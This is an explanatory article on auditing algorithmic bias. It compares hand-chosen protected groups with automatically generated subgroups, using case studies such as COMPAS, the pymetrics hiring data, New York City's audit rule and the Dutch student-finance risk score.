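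A developer who knows a fixed list of groups in advance can correct the model for those groups alone. Training against a search for the worst group protects more groups. Němeček and colleagues trained models on census data with up to 56 million possible groups, and their algorithm needed constraints for at most 47 of them to keep every group's weighted gap within the limit. On new data, the largest weighted gap was often slightly above the limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit.

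For a formal audit, the fixed list seems the better basis because readers can check it and use it to compare models. An auditor can then search separate data for problems the list missed. Before reporting any group found this way, the auditor should test it on fresh records. If the gap appears again, the group can join the list for the next audit.

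## What does the procedure reveal that hand-chosen protected groups do not?

A generated list can add to a hand-chosen one by combining protected attributes, as in "white and over 45", or by including features that discrimination law does not protect, such as prior offences, the lighting in a photograph or the job someone applied for. An auditor who already compares races and age bands could combine them without new data, but would normally leave out unprotected features. In the best-documented cases, those features account for most of what the generated list adds.

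### Prior offences in the COMPAS data

In *Looking for Trouble* (2021), Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis introduced DivExplorer, a tool that finds every combination of feature values shared by a minimum percentage of the dataset and calculates how far each group's rate is from the overall rate. They applied it to COMPAS ratings for 6,172 defendants, using six features: age, race, sex, number of prior offences, type of charge (felony or misdemeanour) and length of stay in jail. They set the minimum group size at 10%, or about 620 people, and did not limit overlap between groups.

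A false positive here is a defendant whom COMPAS rated high-risk but who did not reoffend within two years:

| Group | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| All defendants | 8.8% |
| Black defendants | 13.9% |
| Black men | 15.0% |
| Black men with more than 3 prior offences | 26.7% |
| Black men aged 25 to 45 with more than 3 prior offences | 30.8% |

An audit by race and sex would find a rate of at most 15.0%, a gap of 6.2 points. Adding prior offences, an unprotected feature, causes the largest increase, raising the gap to 17.9 points, and adding age raises it to 22.0. Defendants of any race with more than three prior offences have a rate of 21.9%, so much of the problem is not specific to Black men.

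How much each condition seems to contribute to a subgroup's gap depends on the order in which one adds the conditions. DivExplorer handles this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the conditions in every possible order, records how much the gap changes at each step, and averages the changes for each condition. In the invented test set, women have no gap, manual workers have a gap of 2.3 points, and women in manual jobs have a gap of 15. If "woman" comes first, it adds nothing and "manual worker" then adds 15 points. If "manual worker" comes first, it adds 2.3 points and "woman" then adds 12.7. On average, "manual worker" contributes 8.7 points and "woman" 6.3, even though women as a whole have no gap.

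For Black men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, the prior offences contributed most to the false positive rate, then race, while sex contributed little. The rate is still 29.9% when the group includes women. A maximum overlap of 0.8 would remove the men-only group, because it holds 13% of defendants and lies inside a group that holds 15%. When Pastor and colleagues averaged each condition's effect over all groups above the size limit, being Black raised the false positive rate almost as much as having more than three prior offences.

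These contributions show where a gap lies but don't identify its cause. The method also splits a contribution between conditions that occur together. If two conditions always coincide, each gets half, so adding a close proxy for race to the table could halve the share of a gap that the method attributes to race.

The false negative rate (the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS did not rate high-risk) was 69.8% overall and 92.9% for white defendants over 45. Crossing two protected attributes, race and age, is enough to find that group, but its rate was only the third highest. The highest rate was 93.4%, for defendants aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences and less than a week in jail. The second highest was 93.1%, for defendants with a misdemeanour charge, one to three prior offences and less than a week in jail, none of which is a protected attribute.

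### A gap that the overall rate conceals

DivExplorer also looks for "corrective" conditions, which bring a group's rate closer to the overall one. One of its examples shows that the overall rate can be a misleading reference. The false positive rate was 4.4% among defendants with no prior offences and less than a week in jail, and 8.5% among the Black defendants in that group. The tool lists race as a corrective condition because 8.5% is closer to the overall rate of 8.8%.

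Yet COMPAS wrongly rated these Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as it did the group as a whole. A list of gaps from the overall rate would show almost no gap for them, because their clean records lower their rate about as much as their race raises it. An auditor can catch the disparity by also comparing each subgroup with the broader groups that contain it, or with similar people outside it, as the conditional bias scan does.

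### Smaller groups with larger gaps

Later in 2021, the same three researchers lowered the minimum support on the COMPAS data from 10% to 1.75%, or about 108 people. In *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, the highest false positive rate is 68%, for men under 25 with more than three prior offences. The third group on the list is the first to include race. It consists of Black men under 25 who spent between a week and three months in jail, and its false positive rate is 39%.

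The 68% figure is much less certain than the 30.8% in the earlier audit. The published test statistic is consistent with 15 errors among 22 defendants who did not reoffend, which would give a 95% interval of about 47% to 84%. By the same reasoning, the 30.8% is based on roughly 220 people and has a margin of error of about 6 points. Both gaps are credible enough to report, but the choice of minimum support determines whether race is one of the attributes that define the worst group on the list.

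False negative rates reached 100% in three groups of defendants over 45 with a misdemeanour charge: white defendants, those with no prior offences, and those with one to three. The last two groups include defendants of every race, so the earlier finding about older white defendants may reflect age and type of charge more than race.

The researchers also extended the method to rankings, where the metric can be the share of a group that reaches the top places. In 2023, Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro extended the method further with nested bins.

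Pastor and colleagues tested whether such a list helps people find a problem. They trained a model on COMPAS data with a planted bias against people over 45 with a misdemeanour charge, then asked 35 computer science students to name the groups with the most errors. Of those who saw only examples of right and wrong predictions, 20% named the planted group or one of its two characteristics. Of those who also saw DivExplorer's results, 89% did. Each condition had only about nine students. None worked from a list of protected groups, so the study shows that a generated list helps more than individual cases alone, but not that it helps more than a hand-chosen list.

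### Lighting and image quality in face analysis

Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, crossed demographic features with photo conditions. They trained two types of image model, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, to classify faces as male or female, and tested them on three public collections. For FairFace and UTKFace, they measured brightness and sharpness from the pixels and divided each into low, medium and high levels. For CelebA, they used existing labels such as blur, glasses and make-up. They set a minimum group size but did not publish its value, and they did not limit overlap.

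| Model | Photographs | Overall accuracy | Worst group by one photo condition | Worst combined group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | FairFace | 92.8% | 83.4% (low quality) | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 | UTKFace | 92.3% | 86.6% (bright) | 65.9% |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 98.9% | 89.3% (blurred) | 91.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | FairFace | 93.0% | 87.9% (low quality) | 71.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | UTKFace | 93.7% | 90.7% (bright) | 74.2% |
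| ViT-B/16 | CelebA | 98.7% | 92.8% (glasses) | 90.6% |

In FairFace and UTKFace, the worst combined group is 12 to 21 points below the worst group defined by photo condition alone. Aslam and colleagues conclude that an audit by demographic groups alone can miss large failures. But they give no worst figure for race and age without the photo conditions, so their results do not show how much of the drop a demographic audit would have found. They also don't name the worst groups.

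The worst groups may be small. The worst UTKFace group's accuracy, 65.91% before rounding, matches 29 correct answers out of 44. If the group has 44 people, the 95% interval would run from about 51% to 78%, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain. But chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, even for the worst of several hundred groups, because a model that was equally accurate for everyone would do that badly on a given group of 44 less than once in a million times.

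For ResNet-50 on CelebA, the worst combined group has higher accuracy than blurred photographs as a whole, where accuracy is 89.3%. Dividing the blurred photographs by age or sex must leave at least one part at 89.3% or lower, so either the size limit removed that part or the combinations did not include blur. An audit that listed only combinations would have made this model look better than one that checked single conditions.

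### A hiring tool that passes overall and fails for particular jobs

The clearest evidence for adding an unprotected feature comes from hiring. The US company pymetrics supplied employers with a screening tool that uses a model to recommend applicants based on how they play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. It measures the selection rate, here the share of applications that the tool recommended.

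Under the US "four-fifths rule", a group's selection rate raises concern if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, so the tool passes. Researchers at pymetrics had already published a similar result.

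Bommasani and colleagues then applied the same rule within each position. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false alarms:

| Applicants | Positions tested | Failed before correction | Failed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 |
| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 |
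| White | 877 | 17 | 4 |

The 82 positions that failed for Black applicants received 26% of all applications from Black people, and the 47 that failed for Asian applicants received 15% of all applications from Asian people. If the tool had recommended these applicants as often as it recommended the most-selected group for the same position, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have passed the screening.

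In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, explains that a model might select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. The effect is the same as in Kearns and colleagues' toy example, except that the second feature is a job instead of a protected attribute. Crossing race with sex or age would not necessarily have revealed this imbalance.

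Merging positions into broad occupations hides most of the problem again. In computing and mathematics, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, although 8 of the 48 positions failed after correction. Only architecture and engineering failed as a whole, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on 8 and 10 positions respectively.

### Would a crossing rule have found it?

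Bommasani and colleagues chose to split the data by position because US law judges discrimination job by job. A crossing rule with position among its features would produce the same groups, but common minimum sizes would remove most of them. A minimum support of 1% of the data is about 42,000 applications, and at most 100 of the 1,746 positions could have that many. The average position had 2,404 applications across all races. A minimum of 5% would also remove Black applicants as a whole, who made up 3.6% of all applicants, unless the auditor first dropped everyone who had not stated a race. A fixed count, such as 30 or 50 people, avoids both problems.

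The rule would also need to compare each group's selection rate with that of other applicants for the same position, rather than with the overall rate. If a demanding employer's model recommends only 30% of applicants, every racial group that applies there is far below the overall rate. Subtracting the overall rate would flag all of them without showing whether the model treats them differently.

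The Benjamini–Hochberg correction suits this audit better than most, because applicants submitted only 1.24 applications each on average and different positions therefore drew mostly different people. The four-fifths rule, however, compares each group with the group that has the highest rate. In a position with few applicants, that rate may be high partly by chance, which makes the other groups look worse off than they are.

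About 62% of applicants did not identify with any of the four racial groups in the study. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make them underestimate the problem, since some positions had too few answers to test. They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. A position that fails the test can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law. The researchers recommend that auditors test each position separately, which the official guidance for New York City's hiring audits does not appear to require.

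### Engineers who struggled to name the groups

A hand-chosen list depends on someone knowing which groups to choose. In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report that many engineers at Meta struggled to define protected groups for their models and had no guidelines for doing so. Definitions may also change with the law or company policy, and choosing groups becomes harder as the number of features grows.

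With MCGrad, engineers name features instead of groups. The tool then searches for combinations of feature values and scores where the model's predicted probabilities are too high or too low, corrects them, and repeats the search on the corrected model. It stops when another round no longer improves predictions on data held back for checking. Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live tests on 27 of them, it did significantly better than the existing correction on 24.

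The company's account of engineers' difficulties is based on its own impressions rather than a survey, although Tax and colleagues cite earlier interviews with similar findings. The live tests measured how well the models predicted outcomes overall, so they do not show whether any protected group was treated more fairly.

Tests on 11 public datasets compare the two kinds of list more directly. For each one, Tax and colleagues scored the same model on fewer than 15 hand-chosen groups and on a large set of generated combinations. The score is the strongest statistical evidence of wrong probabilities in any group. A single group with accurate probabilities would score about 1.6 on average. These are the scores before any correction, for five of the datasets:

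| What the model predicts | Everyone together | Worst hand-chosen group | Worst generated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage approval | 1.8 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| Moving home | 6.2 | 9.1 | 52.4 |
| Employment | 51.7 | 45.5 | 87.3 |
| Response to a bank's marketing | 6.0 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Credit card default | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The worst generated group scored higher than the worst hand-chosen one in all 11 datasets. Some of this difference is expected, because the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. The score also rises with the number of people in a group, so a very large group can score high even if its error is small. Chance could explain the difference for credit card default, but it is unlikely to explain the differences for mortgages or moving home.

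The mortgage model's probabilities look accurate for everyone together, somewhat wrong in the worst hand-chosen group and clearly wrong in the worst generated one. When MCGrad had only the features behind the hand-chosen groups, it lowered the worst hand-chosen score from 5.5 to 2.8 but left the worst generated score at 13.9. With every feature, it cut the worst generated score to 4.8. The results for moving home follow the same pattern. This suggests that the worst generated groups depended on unprotected features, because MCGrad could already combine the protected ones freely even without the other features.

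A developer can repair a model for every group on a hand-chosen list without fixing its largest problem. Without the generated groups, the mortgage model would have appeared much better after the repair.

### Choosing groups for correcting a model

The groups that reveal a performance gap may not be the right ones for a developer to use in fixing it. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) starts with a real chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex had not closed the gap. The model was treating chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these were not equally common in men and women. When researchers balanced the test images for these objects, the gap disappeared.

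Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets of images and text. In their X-ray version, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and a pacemaker was the misleading clue. During training, the clue pointed to the right answer in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test data, it was right only half the time. They then applied two methods that give some groups more weight in training, and varied the groups. These are averages over the four datasets, with "sex" standing for the equivalent feature in each:

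| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy for the worse-off sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Clue and true outcome | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Sex, clue and true outcome | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Correcting by sex worked no better than correcting by random groups. The gap grew slightly, but by no more than it varies between training runs. The model keeps relying on the clue because, however much weight each sex gets, the clue still matches the right answer in 80% to 95% of the training cases. Weighting by clue and true outcome can lower that share to 50%, so that the clue no longer helps predict the outcome.

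An audit by sex would have found the gap in false negative rates but suggested the wrong repair. A model that relies on pacemakers to detect fluid will miss it in patients who don't have one. If the table records pacemakers, crossing that feature with sex can show that patients without one have a high false negative rate whether they are men or women.

Dividing the groups more finely did not significantly change the results, so a long generated list need not harm a correction as long as it includes the feature that matters. The experiments cover only one source of bias, a misleading clue that the researchers planted. If a model does badly for a group because the training data contain too few of its members, weighting by that group could work well.

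Aslam and colleagues tried six corrections on their face models, using groups that combined race and age with photo conditions, then repeated the audit. No correction was best in every case. For ResNet-50 on UTKFace, giving small groups more weight raised the worst group's accuracy from 65.9% to 74.2%. A method that concentrates on the groups with the highest loss reduced the gap more, from 26.4 to 16.7 points, but 2.9 points of that reduction came from lower overall accuracy, so the gap alone overstates the method's benefit. All the results come from a single random seed, and with groups this small, a few faces could change which correction performs best.

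### Do the same gaps return in new data?

None of these studies measured how often a generated group's gap recurs in data from a later year or another place. Siegl and colleagues tested groups on held-back parts of the same datasets, which guards against chance findings but doesn't show whether a gap would persist under new conditions. A gap could disappear or move to another group if the model is updated, the applicants differ or a feature is recorded in a new way.

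The hiring records would allow such a test. Among positions whose model and games stayed the same, researchers could identify those that fail for Black applicants in the earlier applications, then count how many fail again in the later ones. Some would probably pass the second time because of the winner's curse. If most failed again, an employer could treat one audit as a reliable guide to the next round of applicants.

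It is also unclear how many separate problems a generated list adds. DivExplorer and CIFA set no maximum overlap, so the same problem can appear more than once in their lists, and the published results for MCGrad give only the worst score. A fair comparison would use one model and one metric, apply the same minimum size to hand-chosen and generated groups, remove near-duplicates, and count the gaps that appear only on the generated list and reappear in fresh data.

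## What do hand-chosen protected groups reveal that the procedure misses?

A generated list leaves out any group that is below the size limit or defined by an attribute missing from the data. An auditor who chooses groups by hand can still report on a small group, and can look for outside figures on a missing attribute.

Auditors also have legal, historical and moral reasons to name groups. An employer has legal duties towards women and Black applicants, so it needs to know how its model treats them even if the largest gap lies elsewhere. History suggests where harm is likely, and an auditor can test a few groups chosen on that basis with a separate false-alarm budget, without correcting for hundreds of others. The moral reason is that people in a very small group can suffer as much from a faulty model as anyone else.

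### Black women at General Motors

In January 1974, General Motors cut the workforce at its St. Louis assembly plant from 8,561 people to 6,378 by laying off the most recently hired workers. Five Black women sued, arguing that the layoffs continued the effects of past discrimination. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant had employed 155 Black women in late 1973, and the layoffs affected all of them except a janitor, the only Black woman who had worked there before 1970.

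About a quarter of all workers lost their jobs, compared with 99% of Black women. But Black women made up only 1.8% of the workforce, so an audit with a minimum support of 2% would have left them out, although a fixed minimum of 50 people would have included them. Weighting the gap by group size would also make it look minor. Hsu and colleagues use this case to explain why subgroups matter, yet they note that the weighted measure "naturally rules out" very small subgroups.

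If the auditor had included hiring dates, a generated list would have shown that recent hires lost their jobs, which was the company's policy, but not why nearly all the Black women were recent hires. The company admitted that it had kept women out of most assembly-line work until 1970. It employed some women to make seats, but none of them were Black. To find this, someone had to ask about Black women in particular and look at the company's past hiring.

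### Which combinations count in law?

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Division* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled that the Black women suing General Motors could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex discrimination claim partly because General Motors had hired women for years, and suggested that the women join another lawsuit alleging race discrimination. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, points out that the women hired in those years were white. As in Kearns and colleagues' toy example, the figure for all women did not show what happened to Black women.

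The district court also worried about new protected groups "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". That is a fair description of crossing, and the main objection to crossing is still that it is unclear where to stop. The appeals court upheld part of the decision for other reasons and did not fully accept the district court's reasoning.

Three years later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had applied for several promotions, and every post had gone to a man or to a woman who was not Black. The lower court found no race discrimination because the man who got the last post was Black, and no sex discrimination partly because women held 16 of the 36 supervisory posts. The Fifth Circuit ruled that an employer can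 discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women, and that both of those groups count as outside the plaintiff's group for such a claim. An audit that follows this reasoning should compare Black women with each of those groups and with the overall average.

The Fifth Circuit also relied on "sex plus" cases, in which courts had protected women with young children and married women. US law has therefore recognised some combinations of a protected attribute with an unprotected one. But courts had refused to protect men with long hair, because hair length is neither an unchangeable trait nor a basic right such as marriage. A crossing rule would treat "woman with young children" and "man with long hair" alike, and the data don't show that only the first is legally protected.

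Courts can also, in effect, impose a minimum size. Crenshaw describes *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a case about promotions in which the courts did not let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees, so she could use only the statistics on Black women. Promoting two of them to supervisor would have brought their number up to the expected level, and the appeals court was unwilling to infer discrimination from so small a gap. An audit that reports results for women, for Black employees and for Black women at least lets readers see the broader pattern when the smallest group is too small to support a conclusion by itself.

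### New York's rule for hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to commission a yearly audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law a first in the US. The *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York requires the auditor to calculate a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. The rule thus crosses two hand-chosen features. Two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, and their 14 combinations make 23 groups.

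The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get its "impact ratio". An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group with less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and publish the group's size and selection rate. Readers can calculate the ratio from the published rates.

The rule includes an invented example with 2,571 applicants. These are five of its groups:

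| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9% | 0.90 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The ratio in the last row is the only one of the 23 below the four-fifths rule's limit of 0.8. Because the group is below 2%, an auditor could leave its ratio out, and all the remaining ratios would be acceptable. But selecting one more of these 17 women would raise the ratio to 0.90. The 95% interval for their selection rate runs from about 22% to 64%, so the ratio is too uncertain to show whether there is a problem.

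The weakness of a percentage limit is that it can include a very small group in one audit and exclude a larger group from another. The rule's second example has only 168 applicants, so an auditor must calculate ratios for groups of four people. One of these groups ties for the highest rate because three of its four members scored above the median. In the first example, an auditor could leave out a group of 32.

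Leaving out a small group can also change the other groups' ratios. Suppose the group with the highest selection rate, 60%, has 1% of applicants, and the next two groups have rates of 50% and 42%. The third group's ratio is 0.70 if the smallest group is the reference, and 0.84 if the smallest group is left out.

An audit may also pool data from several employers and types of job, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Pooling can hide the position-level gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found. The law does not require an employer to act on a poor result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

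### What the published audits show

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits that companies had published by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so an audit by sex alone would have found none of them.

The 2% exclusion often removed the ratios for Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants. Auditors also disagreed about which groups could serve as the reference. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the reference is the group with the highest selection rate.

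The most common problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The rule's first example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black women, the ratio for Black women could range from 0.35, if the tool selected none of them, to 1.50, if it selected them all.

That assumption is extreme. If Black women made up the same share of the unknown applicants as of the known ones, there would be about 16 of them, and the ratio would be between 0.80 and 0.97. Gerchick and colleagues applied both assumptions to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme one and 28% under the milder one.

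Auditors could narrow these ranges by publishing the selection rate for people with unknown characteristics, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend but the rule does not require. The city's guidance forbids auditors from filling the gaps by using software to guess applicants' race or sex. It allows test data when there are too few real records, but sets no standards for that data. Some audits used random numbers as scores, so they did not measure how the tool treats real applicants.

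Missing race and sex data affects hand-chosen groups more than groups defined by job or region, which employers already record. It also weakens any generated group that includes race or sex.

Few employers appear to publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues found them for only about 2% of the Fortune 500 and knew of no enforcement action under the law. Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, warns that the responsible agency is becoming more aggressive in general.

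### The Dutch student-finance algorithm

In some audits, the protected attribute is missing for everyone. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education scored students who received a grant for living away from their parents, to help decide whose address to check. The score depended mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, and 60 or more counted as high risk. For example, a student aged 19 or 20 who lived one to two kilometres from their parents normally scored 102 in the lowest level of vocational education and 68 at university.

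The algorithm did not use ethnicity, but it contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, meaning they or a parent was born outside Europe. In 2024, the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on origin. They used clustering, which sorts similar people into groups:

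1. Start with all students in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster in which the high-risk label varies most.
3. Split it in two by education, age and distance, placing each student in the part whose typical values are closest to their own.
4. Keep the split if both parts are large enough.
5. Repeat until no further split is possible.

They formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences on the rest, with a Bonferroni correction. To check the results, they obtained official figures on how many students had a non-European background in each combination of education, age and distance. Every combination falls entirely within one cluster, so they could estimate each cluster's make-up without knowing any individual's origin. These are the results for 2014:

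| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: university students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2: mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3: more vocational students and students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most high-risk labels also had the largest share of students with a non-European background. The 2019 data showed the same pattern, with two clusters.

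This result is unsurprising. The clusters used the same three features as the score (education, age and distance), so the label was bound to vary between them. Without the figures on origin, either clustering or crossing those features would only have recovered the agency's scoring rule.

An investigation limited to the flagged cluster would also have missed most of the people affected. By these estimates, about 41,000 of the students had a non-European background, but only 14,000 of them, roughly a third, were in cluster 3. Holstege and colleagues also left out 34,050 students whose risk was unknown, for example because there was no record of how far they lived from their parents.

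The official figures allow a more direct comparison. If students of both backgrounds were equally likely to be high risk within each cluster, about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of everyone else would be high risk overall. An auditor could improve this rough estimate by using the separate combinations instead of three clusters. The original audit, by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit, used the official figures to look for bias directly.

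Neither approach could show whether the algorithm made more mistakes about one group, because the agency had checked the actual living arrangements of only 3,179 students. Clustering might still prompt an auditor to ask who lives near their parents and attends vocational college. But someone would then have to suspect a link with migration and request the figures, which amounts to choosing a protected group by hand.

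### Attributes and categories that both approaches miss

Both kinds of list depend on which attributes a dataset records. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 36 datasets used in 280 fairness experiments. All eight sets of laws and human rights declarations they reviewed protect religion, but none of the datasets recorded it. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no experiment used them as protected attributes. Measures of wealth or social status were more common, but researchers often ignored those too.

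Privacy law explains part of this, since European rules restrict the use of data on religion and health. Simson and colleagues argue that habit also matters, because researchers keep reusing the same datasets and few attributes. Legal minimums can have a similar effect. Nearly all the New York audits covered only the sex and race categories that the city requires, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend adding others, such as age, disability and pregnancy.

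Broad categories can hide a group even when the data include the relevant attribute. US government statistics, for example, have classified Middle Eastern and North African people as white. Suppose they make up 5% of white applicants, and a model selects 30% of them and 52% of other white applicants. The rate for all white applicants is then 50.9%, which looks normal. Crossing race with sex or job cannot separate the two groups, though language or country of birth might roughly separate them. Similarly, the Dutch category of "non-European migration background" covers both students with an American parent and students with Moroccan parents.

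Simson and colleagues found that researchers often delete small minorities from their data or merge them into "other", sometimes just so that only two groups remain. After that, neither a generated nor a hand-chosen list can recover the lost groups. An auditor should therefore ask for the original categories before choosing any groups.

### Reporting both kinds of group

The two lists have different weaknesses, so a sensible audit would combine them:

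1. Before seeing any results, name the groups that matter for legal or historical reasons, and write down the reason for each.
2. Report every named group whatever its size, with its count, its rate and an interval designed for small samples.
3. Put the named groups first in the overlap check and exempt them from it, so that only generated groups can be dropped.
4. Add the generated groups that pass the size and overlap limits.
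5. Report people with unknown protected attributes as a separate group.

Suppose a test set of 10,000 people includes 40 who are blind, and the model's overall error rate is 10%. A minimum subgroup size of 50 would exclude them. But if the model is wrong about 12 of the 40, their error rate is 30%, with an interval of about 18% to 45%, which is strong evidence of a problem. If it is wrong about five of them, the interval is about 5% to 26%. The report should then call the result inconclusive, so that nobody mistakes it for a pass.

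Reporting results for very small groups can harm privacy. In New York's second example, readers learn that three of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median. Statistics Netherlands, which supplied the Dutch figures, rounds numbers to the nearest ten and does not publish results for groups of fewer than ten people. An auditor could do the same in the public report, name the affected groups, and give the full figures to a regulator.

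The named list also needs a limit. Adding disability as a yes-or-no attribute and age in three bands would raise New York's 23 groups to 3 × 8 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 287. Reporting all of them regardless of size would bring back the problems the size limit is meant to solve. A reasonable compromise is to name each protected attribute on its own, plus combinations that courts have recognised or that have a documented history of discrimination, and let the crossing rule cover the other combinations.

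When a generated group defined without protected attributes has a large gap, the auditor should check who belongs to it. In the Dutch case, the official figures showed that vocational students living near their parents were much more likely to have a non-European background, which made the gap for these students possible evidence of indirect discrimination. Without those figures, it could have looked as if a reasonable way of targeting checks had produced the gap.
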